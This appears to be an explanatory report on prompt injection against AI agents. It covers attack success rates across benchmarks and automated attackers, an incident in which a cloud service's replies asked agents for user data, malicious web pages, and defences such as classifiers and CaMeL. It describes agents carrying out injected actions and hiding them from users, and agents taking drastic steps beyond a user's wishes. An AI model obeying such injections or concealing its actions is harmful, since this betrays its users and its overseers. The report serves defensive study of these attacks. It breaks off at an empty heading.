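Prompt injection is better defined by the author's authority than by the form of the text. An instruction in an email is an injection if the user never gave its author any authority, or if the instruction exceeds the authority the user gave. If the user has authorized an accountant to make requests and a thief takes over the accountant's mailbox, the thief's instructions are injections too, even though the assistant cannot tell.

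Some deceptions are ordinary fraud and contain no instructions to the model. If the manager asks the assistant to pay the cleaning company's latest invoice, and a forger has sent one with a false amount, the model does what the manager asked based on bad information. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would pay the invoice, so the wholesaler would need to check the amount some other way.

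### Alibaba Cloud's requests to visiting agents

In December 2026, a case came to light in which the instructions came from the service the agent was using. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer was working with the Chinese cloud company's official command-line tool when, after about an hour of normal use, ordinary queries began to return errors. Some of the responses contained a long request in English, addressed to the AI agent running the tool, for the user's login name and email address, the computer's public IP address, the agent's model name and the location of the project's code. The request also covered the agent's current task, its instructions and limits, and the tools it could use.

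The developer supplied none of this. He checked that the connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's systems, and found that the text appeared only when a request was labelled as coming from the official tool. On 2 December the company confirmed that it had sent the text. It described the text as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and said it would stop returning such measures as prompts. The developer had found that a single request could produce the text, which doesn't fully fit that explanation, although his earlier hour of heavy use may have caused his account to be flagged. Another user could not reproduce the behaviour. Nobody has shown that any agent sent the information, and the company has not said whether it received any.

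The developer had chosen to connect his agent to Alibaba Cloud, but he had authorised the company only to answer queries about his cloud account, not to give his agent new tasks. His queries needed none of the information the company asked for. If an agent had complied, this would have been prompt injection by the definition above, even though no intruder was involved and the company may have been trying to detect abuse, which is a legitimate aim. No agent is known to have complied.

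Services routinely send their clients legitimate instructions. A program may receive an error message with instructions to wait 30 seconds or log in again, and an MCP server may refuse a request and name the missing permission. Those messages concern the request the client has just made, and ordinary software can handle them according to a published standard, with the user's approval where necessary. Alibaba Cloud's text, however, required the model to read a paragraph of English and decide whether to hand over its user's details. The valid certificate proved only who had sent the text, so it could not help with that decision.

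## How often prompt injection succeeds

An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which an attacker reaches their goal. Published rates for prompt injection vary widely, even for a single model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) reports that an older model, Claude Opus 5, followed injected instructions in 0.4% of attempts in one test and 91% in another. Both figures are probably right, because the tests set different tasks and used very different attackers.

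### What the rate counts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran it with several model developers and the British and American government AI institutes. In each scenario, an agent was partway through a task, such as checking a mailbox for urgent messages. The participant wrote one piece of content that the agent would read next, trying to make it take a specific harmful action, such as marking an important email as read.

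After removing duplicates, the researchers had 271,588 attempts. Participants submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions. The researchers report success per attempt, which seems fairer because participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit.

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded in only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but those 60 or so successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, or 35%. The per-attempt rate matters more to a wholesaler that mostly receives untargeted spam, because it estimates how likely the next malicious email is to work. A bank that criminals will probe for months should look at the per-scenario rate, which shows how many set-ups a persistent attacker can eventually break.

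Success rates also depend on how success is defined. In most of the competition's scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and then give the user a final reply that didn't reveal it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts but concealed it in only about half of those, for a success rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5 concealed it about a quarter of the time, so it must have carried out the action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its success rate. Measuring concealment makes sense because a user who notices an attack can sometimes undo it, but if the assistant has just paid a stranger, the money may be gone even if the reply reveals the payment.

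### Repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If k attempts are independent and all have the same chance, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 1% chance per attempt, 15 attempts give the attacker a 14% chance of at least one success, and 200 attempts give 87%.

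Anthropic's system cards report results at several values of k on a Gray Swan benchmark, a fixed collection of attacks that worked in Gray Swan's competitions. Fable 5.1 failed 0.1% of the time when the attacker had one attempt. From that rate, the formula predicts 1.5% at 15 attempts, but the reported figure is 1.0%. The table makes the same comparison for other models, including one from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. The last row uses a figure VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 card, for a test in which the agent operates a computer through its screen.

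| Model and test | Success at one attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, benchmark, September | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, benchmark, September | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, benchmark, September | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, benchmark, July | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, February | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

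It would be easy to take the first row as evidence that the attempts were not independent, but rounding can explain it. A figure of 0.1% could stand for anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, for which the formula gives between 0.7% and 2.2%. Anthropic also gives the underlying count, five successes in 7,124 runs. That is 0.07%, and the formula turns it into 1.05%, almost exactly the reported figure. (The count is only a rough check, because Anthropic seems to have averaged its headline figures in some other way. It splits Fable 5's runs into two groups with success rates of 1.13% and 1.43%, both well above the headline 0.6%.)

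Rounding can't explain the other rows. The lowest rate that rounds to 0.4% is 0.35%, which would still give 5.1% for Opus 5. The most likely reason for these gaps is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Putting an average rate into the formula overstates the risk when scenarios differ in this way. Suppose a test has ten scenarios. In one, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and in the other nine, no attempt works. The average rate is 1%, so the formula predicts success in 14% of scenarios after 15 attempts. The attacker actually has a 79% chance in the weak scenario and none in the rest, which averages to 8%.

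Opus 4.6 is the clearest case. Its 78.6% rate equals 11 scenarios out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests used 14 scenarios. If the February test also had 14, all 200 attempts failed in three of them, although the average attempt succeeded more than one time in six.

The formula's estimate can also be too low if an attacker learns from each failure. The competition as a whole showed little sign of this, since successes rose roughly in line with attempts. But some models began to fail faster partway through, possibly because participants were reusing a technique that had worked.

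An attack that has already worked is more likely to succeed than a new one. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, the formula's assumptions imply about one success. If the thousand agents use the same model in much the same way, the email is more likely to fail on almost all of them or succeed on hundreds, depending on whether the sender has found wording that works.

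### The Gray Swan competition and benchmark

The competition's conditions favoured the attacker. Participants could see the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to cause, while a stranger writing to the wholesaler's office manager would know neither. The organisers also asked providers to switch off any separate filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks that have one chance to work. The agent answered only once, so the results don't measure what an attacker could do over several exchanges.

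Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools (4.8% of attempts), followed by computer use (3.1%) and coding (2.5%). The researchers suspect the coding rate was lower because they built those scenarios from real transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training. Across all 13 models, those that did better on a hard science test were only slightly more resistant, and the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. The company that trained the model made more difference. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

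All 13 models are now old, but the competition is still useful for showing how well attacks transfer from one model to another. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One participant's set of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 original scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who can't practise on the wholesaler's assistant may therefore do almost as well by practising on the most resistant model available to the public.

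Gray Swan builds its benchmark from attacks that transfer well. The September version has 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios. Anthropic describes these scenarios as a new set, although the competition's final results also covered 37. Anthropic reports results only for models that participants had not attacked in the source competitions, because attackers tailor their attacks to the models they target, and those models do worse as a result.

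| Model | July version, 15 attempts | September version, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (July) and Fable 5 (September) | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |

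Opus 5's rate more than doubled between July and September, although the model itself had not changed. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks, which made the test harder or at least different. Anthropic had also changed what it was testing. In July the model answered every request itself. By September, separate classifiers were checking requests for dangerous material on hacking or biology, and some of the requests they flagged went to an older model, usually Opus 4.8. This fallback, as Anthropic calls it, made little difference to the benchmark results of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so the new attacks probably explain most of the rise for Opus 5 as well. On the September version of the test, Fable 5.1's rate of 1.0% was almost four-fifths lower than Opus 5's. Comparing it with Opus 5's July rate of 2.0% would make the reduction look like only half.

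Anthropic competes with the companies whose results it publishes here, but it didn't design the benchmark alone. Gray Swan built it with the two government institutes and several developers, and ran the September tests itself. The comparison may even favour the other companies, since their models ran in their public versions, possibly with extra protections, while Anthropic left out its own injection-specific defences. The gap is also large. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time in July, more often than 15 attempts did against Opus 5.

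Google's models have improved. The 2,679 attacks from the competition succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, although participants had developed some of those attacks on the older model. Even so, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, an account from Google's security team (Gavish, 2026), warns that a company can't solve indirect injection once and move on.

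Developers may also get to know a fixed set of attacks. After the first competition, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks that had worked on its own models and on open-weight ones, for robustness research. If Gray Swan has done the same since, companies could have trained newer models on attacks much like those in the benchmark. Older tests such as AgentDojo and InjecAgent, both from 2024, helped establish the field but are no longer informative. By July, Anthropic considered most public benchmarks too easy to distinguish one Claude model from the next.

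### Attackers trained on the test

The September card also includes a much harsher test using Shade, an automated attacker also from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer ones on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic ran most of its adaptive tests both with and without injection probes, a safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on them. The table counts the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, with the models' extended reasoning on.

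| Test, September 2026 | Fable 5.1 without probes | Fable 5.1 with probes | Sonnet 5 without probes | Sonnet 5 with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade attacker | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Computer use, Shade attacker | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 |

Fable 5.1 had the best result on the benchmark but failed in 31 of the 40 coding scenarios here, while the less capable Sonnet 5 failed in only seven. This is partly because Anthropic's hacking classifier flagged so many of Fable 5.1's coding requests as dangerous that Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and no attack succeeded in any of them. Sonnet 5 answered all its own requests.

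The July card supports this explanation. Sonnet 5 failed in the same number of scenarios in both months, with and without probes, so the test seems not to have changed. Opus 5's failures rose from 13 scenarios to 27 once the fallback was included. Mythos 5 failed in eight scenarios in July, while Fable 5, the same model with stricter safeguards, failed in 31 in September. A safeguard against people misusing the model had made its users more vulnerable to injection. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and is working on how its classifiers interact.

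This result doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is immune on its own. When none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 0.8% for 369 attempts. Those attempts also included only requests that the classifier let through, and the attacks it diverted may have been the most likely to fool the model.

The fallback does not fully explain the difference, because it also handled about half of the benchmark's coding runs. Opus 4.8 followed the injected instructions in one of 1,653 benchmark runs (0.06%) and in 9.77% of attempts against Shade, about 160 times as often. Most of that difference must come from the attacks and scenarios, since the model was the same. The benchmark uses attacks that people wrote earlier for other models, while the Shade attacker had practised on the exact situation it would meet. The results suggest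 that a deployer is much safer from general-purpose attacks than from an attacker who has rehearsed on a copy of its set-up.

Few real attackers could rehearse this thoroughly, because they rarely know the details of the target agent and 200 attempts on one firm might well attract attention. Rehearsal is more realistic for widely used products, because an attacker can install the same coding agent and practise on it in private.

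Gray Swan has since trained a stronger version of Shade. On the same scenarios, it succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 91% against Opus 5. Every success against Fable 5.1 again came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. The successful attacks on Opus 5 worked on that model itself. Probes lowered the success rate against Opus 5 from 91% to 18% of attempts, yet the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Blocking four in five attacks therefore makes little difference against an attacker who can try 200 times, though it is valuable against one who can try only once.

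### Computer and browser use

A computer-use agent works with screenshots, a mouse pointer and a keyboard. In February, computer use was the weak point of Anthropic's models, as the figure for Opus 4.6 shows. In July, Shade succeeded in 7.1% of its attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.5% against Opus 5. By September, it succeeded in only two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1, and the fallback handled a smaller share of requests, about 10%.

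In September, five attacks succeeded against Opus 5 and two against Fable 5.1, a difference Anthropic rightly treats as noise. Fable 5.1 did worse at the same activity on the benchmark, where most of its failures came in computer use. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time in computer use, compared with 0.3% in coding and never in tool use. The Shade test had only 14 scenarios, so it may have missed the situations in which the model is weak.

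Anthropic's own test for browser agents has 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, Fable 5.1 failed in 29 of the 1,100 attempts, across ten scenarios. The fallback models accounted for 21 of the 29 failures. Sonnet 5 failed in two scenarios and Fable 5 in 18.

Anthropic then switched on what it calls auto mode, which combines the probes with a second check on the tool calls the model proposes. No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and one succeeded against Fable 5. The result is impressive, and it is closer to what users get because Anthropic's Cowork product always runs at least the probes. But the attacks came from earlier testing against Opus 4.7, and the attacker couldn't adjust them to the new models or to auto mode. The test therefore doesn't show how well auto mode would resist someone working specifically to defeat it.

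These results may already be out of date, because *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the next version on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. If fewer blocked requests mean fewer handovers to an older model, Fable 5.2's coding results could differ a good deal from Fable 5.1's even if the two models resist injection equally well.

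### Injections on the public web

Laboratory tests can't show how often anyone attacks real agents. In April 2026, Google published a search for injections on the public web. It used Common Crawl, an archive that takes a monthly snapshot of two to three billion pages. The main difficulty was false positives, because most of the text that looks like an injection turns out to be a research paper, blog post or security article about injections. Google therefore narrowed the results in three steps:

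1. Software searched the pages for phrases that are common in known injections.
2. Gemini judged what each suspicious passage was for, and whether it belonged to the page's subject or looked out of place.
3. People reviewed the results by hand.

Much of what remained was harmless. Some site owners hid jokes that would make an AI assistant change its tone, and others asked assistants to include useful context when summarising the page. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over their rivals. Some owners wanted to keep AI agents away, and at least one did so by sending them to a page that never finishes loading.

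A small number of pages were designed to steal data, and several contained commands meant to delete the files of anyone whose AI agent followed them. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work, and most of the malicious pages looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google did not find significant use of the more advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

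Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Three months is also a short period, and the snapshots vary in size, which could account for part of the increase if Google didn't adjust for it. The finding is reasonable evidence that more people are trying this, but not enough to forecast how fast the practice will grow. Google expects it to grow in scale and sophistication, mainly because agents have become more useful targets and attackers can now automate their work, but the search measured neither of these changes.

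Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* combined Google's findings with a report that the security company Forcepoint published the same week, and described the web as slowly filling up with traps for AI agents. Google's own account is more restrained. Forcepoint sells protection against such threats, and a vendor's examples can prove that attacks exist without showing that they are common.

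Google's search started from known phrases, so it would miss an injection that a careful attacker had worded differently. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. The pages Google found were all attempts, and there is no indication of how many agents read them or followed the injected instructions.

For the office assistant, the most important missing figure is the share of emails that contain injections. Suppose the assistant reads 10,000 messages a year, and each injection has a 0.1% chance of working. If one message in 1,000 contains an injection, the assistant faces ten attempts a year and has about a 1% chance of obeying one. If the share is one in 100,000, it receives an injection about once every ten years. The wholesaler can't tell from Google's search of public web pages which share is closer to the truth, and both estimates would be too low if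 a criminal targeted the firm specifically.

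## Defences against prompt injection

Some defences against prompt injection train the model to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources. Others add classifiers, which are separate models that check tool results for injections or block dangerous tool calls. A third approach restricts the agent's software so that certain attacks fail even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. Only these restrictions can offer a guarantee, but they also tend to limit what the agent can do for its user more than the other defences do.

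### Training models to rank instructions

OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) traced many injections to the fact that models often gave a developer's instructions no more priority than text from users and third parties. OpenAI therefore began training models to rank instructions by source. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust* gives the current order as system, developer, user, tool. For the wholesaler's assistant, the provider's safety rules would come first, then the firm's standing instructions, then the manager's request, and last the text of an email.

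*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data OpenAI now uses to defend against prompt injection. The model receives conflicting messages and earns a reward if it follows the higher-ranked one. The 2024 version relied on another language model to judge the answers, which introduced errors. The new tasks are simple enough for a short program to mark. For instance, if a developer's message forbids a word and a tool result contains an instruction to use it, the program only has to search the answer for that word.

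The training raised GPT-5-Mini's robustness score from 84.1% to 94.1%, reducing failures by more than 60%. The score covers conflicts between instructions in general, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed against an agent with a mailbox. Guo and colleagues also warn that a model can learn the shortcut of refusing whenever messages seem to conflict, which looks safe in a test but makes the model tiresome to use.

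Providers also train models on attacks that have already worked. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that searches for weaknesses in the agent of its Atlas browser. One malicious email it wrote led the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of the out-of-office reply the user had requested. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent to ignore the attacks it finds. It hopes to find them before outsiders do, helped by its access to the agent's private reasoning and by having far more computing power than most criminals.

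A model trained to separate instructions from data is the easiest protection for a deployer to adopt, because it requires no change to the agent's software and adds no delay. But a firm that rents a model can't train it and has to rely on the provider's tests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also calls the separation that such training achieves "probabilistic at best".

A fixed ranking also works badly for delegated tasks. If a manager tells the assistant to do whatever the accountant's email asks, the email still ranks last because it is a tool result.

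Developers can do something similar with fewer resources by marking outside text in the prompt, for example with special tags. David C notes that Microsoft found this makes injection harder. But in tests by Wang and colleagues, simple markers and reminders gave almost no protection, though they also had almost no downside.

### Classifiers and Claude Code's auto mode

A classifier can inspect a tool result before the model acts on it, but an attacker can phrase the same request in endless ways. David C is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases. A trained classifier recognises more variations than a list of phrases does, but it can still miss an unfamiliar one.

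Another classifier can inspect the tool call that the model proposes. The attacker's wording matters less at this stage because, however the attacker phrases the email, a successful attack still produces a call to send the bank's letter to a stranger, which the manager never asked for.

Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses both kinds. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user to approve commands and changes to files, and users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Auto mode gives most of that work to software:

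1. Claude proposes a tool call. If the call only reads something, or edits a file inside the project, it goes ahead without further checks.
2. For anything else, a classifier gives a quick yes or no. Anthropic has tuned it to block when in doubt.
3. If the quick check flags the call, the classifier considers the same evidence again, this time reasoning at length, and either allows the call or blocks it.
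4. After a block, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring in the user.
5. When a call does run, an injection probe scans its result. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning before Claude reads it.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic withholds tool results because they might contain an injection. It also withholds Claude's explanations because a misled model could generate a persuasive justification for a bad action.

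Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the full process 0.4%. If the office assistant made 300 calls a week and the same rates applied, the quick check would wrongly block about 25 of them and the full process about one. But the full process let more bad calls through, missing 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, compared with 1.8% for the quick check.

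The full process also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. None of the cases involved an attacker, so this is not a miss rate for prompt injection. They were closer to the PocketOS deletion, in which an agent took a drastic step to solve an ordinary problem.

Anthropic argues that the two layers strengthen each other, since an injection must evade the probe and then produce a call that the classifier allows. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and the misses were independent, only 1% would get past both. Some attacks, such as a forged invoice with a false account number, are hard for both layers to catch. The invoice contains no instruction for the probe to detect, and the user did request the payment. The classifier can't read the invoice, so it can't check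 where the account number came from. Anthropic accepts this limitation because withholding such content shields the classifier from injected text.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that most individual and team plans would use auto mode by default, and reported that it had caught more dangerous commands than manual review in the company's tests. An outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. But according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode on 26 August, with a success rate of 60% to 80% over a handful of runs.

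Both results can be right, because his attack was not among the 72 scenarios. Even if those had been a random sample of all possible scenarios, up to about 4% of the rest could still be breakable after a test in which no attack succeeded. Attackers don't choose scenarios at random, so their real margin for success is wider.

### Legitimate actions that look like attacks

Some guardrails try to catch injections by estimating how much a proposed action depends on the user's request and how much on outside text, for example by removing each in turn. They treat an action that depends mainly on outside text as suspicious.

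However, ordinary tasks also depend on outside text. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without supplying her account number. The agent has to get the number from a tool, but the user still chose to pay Alice. The researchers built 24 pairs of cases in which the agent made exactly the same authorised call, with a necessary detail supplied by the user in one version and by a legitimate tool in the other. In all 24 pairs, the call looked more like an attack when the detail came from the tool.

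On average, this harmless change moved the score more than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one. Unauthorised actions still scored worse overall, so the measure does detect real attacks, but it can't reliably distinguish an agent that has been fooled from one that has looked something up.

Guardrails can block a lot of legitimate work. One monitor reduced attack success from 16% to zero but cut the share of tasks completed from 60% to 28%. Another guardrail, AttriGuard, blocked 47% of authorised actions and 36% of matching unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It did better in a live test with conflicting outside text, where it reduced the unauthorised outcome from 24% of runs to 3%. The matched cases were few and artificial, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often a real office would notice the problem. The results still suggest that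 buyers should test a guardrail on tasks that require looking things up.

### Two models instead of one

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (April 2023), Willison proposed a design that doesn't depend on recognising attacks. It splits the agent's work between a privileged model, which receives the user's request and can use tools but never reads outside text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, ordinary software stores the summary under a label. The privileged model can then use the label to ask the software to display the summary, without reading it.

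An injected instruction can manipulate the quarantined model, but that model can't send mail or make payments. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such designs, concludes that an injection can't add a tool call to the agent's plan.

Injected text that cannot change an agent's plan can still corrupt the data that the plan uses. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how researchers at Google DeepMind found this flaw in a defence he had proposed. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. If an attacker has planted text in them, the model may return the attacker's address instead, and the agent will follow its plan but send the document to the attacker.

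### A payment under CaMeL

The same researchers designed CaMeL to address this. It keeps the two models and adds labels, called capabilities, that record each value's sources and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). It also adds rules about how the agent may use the data. These rules are small programs that allow or refuse each tool call.

Suppose the wholesaler's assistant used CaMeL, and the manager asked it to pay the cleaning company's latest invoice and tell them the money was on its way. The wholesaler has set two rules. Payments may go only to a saved payee whom the manager has named, and the manager must confirm any amount that comes from outside text. Mail may go only to addresses from the manager or the firm's address book, unless the manager approves another. The task would then run like this:

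1. The privileged model reads the manager's request and writes a short program with four steps: fetch the company's latest email, extract the total, pay the saved payee that total, and send a standard message to the company's saved address. The plan is now fixed, and no outside text has entered it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first step. It labels the email as coming from outside the firm.
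3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model and asks for the total, accepting only a number. If the email also contains a hidden request for the bank's latest letter, the quarantined model has no means of fetching it.
4. The model returns 140. The interpreter stores the number and gives it the same label as the email, because the number came from there.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the rule. The payee came from the manager, so it passes. The amount came from outside, so the manager sees a request to confirm 140 euros.
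6. The manager agrees, and the payment goes through. The message then passes its own check, because the address came from the firm's address book.

| What a malicious email attempts | Two models without labels | CaMeL with these rules |
|---|---|---|
| To have the bank's letter sent to a stranger | Fails, because the plan has no such step | Fails for the same reason |
| To supply a false reply address, if the plan takes the address from the email | Succeeds | The manager must approve the address |
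| To supply a false total below 200 euros | Succeeds | Succeeds only if the manager confirms the total |

CaMeL also helps protect privacy. The privileged model never receives the contents of the mailbox, and a small model on the firm's own computer can read an invoice. Willison points out that the provider of the large model would then receive only the manager's request. An intruder who copied prompts from a hosting firm, as happened in 2026, would get much less.

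*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, while the agent performed about as well as before. This result is better than most filters achieve, and it doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacks were. CaMeL's designers wrote that it had not fully solved prompt injection, mainly because people have to write and update the rules. If the rules are too strict, users get constant approval requests and stop reading them.

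*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that the design inherently rules out tasks whose steps are in untrusted data. If the manager asks the assistant to follow the instructions in the accountant's email, the privileged model can't write a plan because it isn't allowed to read those instructions. One variation writes the plan a line at a time, but it still keeps outside text away from the privileged model.

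Poisoned tool descriptions are another gap, because the planning model has to read them and most system designs treat them as trustworthy. The attack by Shi and colleagues got past two such designs, DRIFT and Progent. They didn't test CaMeL, but its fixed plan would offer little protection if a malicious description had shaped it.

### False data in a permitted action

An attacker who can't change which action an agent takes may still be able to change the details. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this parameter poisoning. The agent makes the payment or booking the user asked for, but with a recipient, amount or place the attacker supplied. The researchers built 144 tasks from AgentDojo and ran each with and without an attack. The table gives their results with Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, as the agent.

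| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 93% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text | 92% | 69% |
| MELON, which runs the agent again without the user's request and compares | 87% | 79% |
| DRIFT, which restricts steps and parameters | 86% | 40% |
| CaMeL with its policies | 44% | 0.7% |
| AuthorityFlow, the researchers' own system | 83% | 9% |

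Most of these defences check for a suspicious instruction or an unexpected action, but the attacks here often involved neither. CaMeL stopped all but one of the 144 attacks, but the agent completed fewer than half of its ordinary tasks. Similarly, GPT-4o completed 40% of its tasks, and 2% of attacks succeeded.

CaMeL was much less useful in this test than in AgentDojo, probably because these tasks depend heavily on details from outside text, which CaMeL's policies treat as untrusted. The test used CaMeL in its standard form, so a deployer who wrote rules for its own tasks might get better results. Still, the test indicates that CaMeL must either refuse outside data in important parameters, which blocks many legitimate tasks, or let the data through, including some that is false.

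AuthorityFlow tries to avoid that choice by deciding which sources may determine each detail. For a bank transfer, the saved payee record might be allowed to determine the account number, while the text of an email might not. The system decides this before it considers the actual values, so an attacker's text can't change the decision later. It then traces each value back to its source. A language model does much of this work, so the defence offers no guarantee. Attack success rose from 9% to 24% when the researchers used a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, for the checks.

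Tracing also can't show whether information from an approved source is correct, so a false total sent from the cleaning company's real mailbox could still get through.

### Following information through an agent

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, a technique that long predates language models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* distinguishes it from sandboxing, which confines a program to certain files or networks. A sandbox determines whether an agent can reach the customer table, while information-flow control restricts where the table's data may go once the agent has read it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where an injected instruction could still make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message. A check on the data's origin could stop that message.

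The office assistant would need two kinds of label. One would mark data as trusted or untrusted, to prevent a stranger's text from affecting who gets paid. The other would mark data as confidential or public, to prevent customers' addresses from leaving the firm. When the assistant combines several pieces of data, the result is untrusted if any piece is untrusted, and confidential if any piece is confidential.

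That rule is safe but imprecise. If a model summarises one confidential letter and 39 advertisements, nobody can say for certain which parts of the summary came from the letter, so the software has to treat all of it as confidential. After enough steps, most of what the agent holds may carry the strictest labels, and it can do very little without asking someone.

Labels can also miss the influence of untrusted text on a choice. Suppose the plan is to pay an invoice today if the email calls it urgent, and otherwise on Friday. The payment contains nothing from the email, so a system that tracks only data will not flag it, even though the sender determined its timing. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found a gap of this sort in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to close the gap by also labelling whatever depends on such a choice, which will presumably lead to more refusals.

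Researchers have extended the approach in other directions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies it to groups of agents, where one agent may pass on injected text from a database. The receiving agent treats the message as untrusted data, so the text can't alter its plan. CaMeL checks each call only when it is about to run, so a long task may fail at the last step because the plan didn't include a required approval. Nikolaou and colleagues instead check the whole plan before it starts. Their system would reject such a plan, report which rule it breaks and prompt the planning model to repair it. It also rejects some safe plans because it simplifies loops in the program.

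### The Rule of Two

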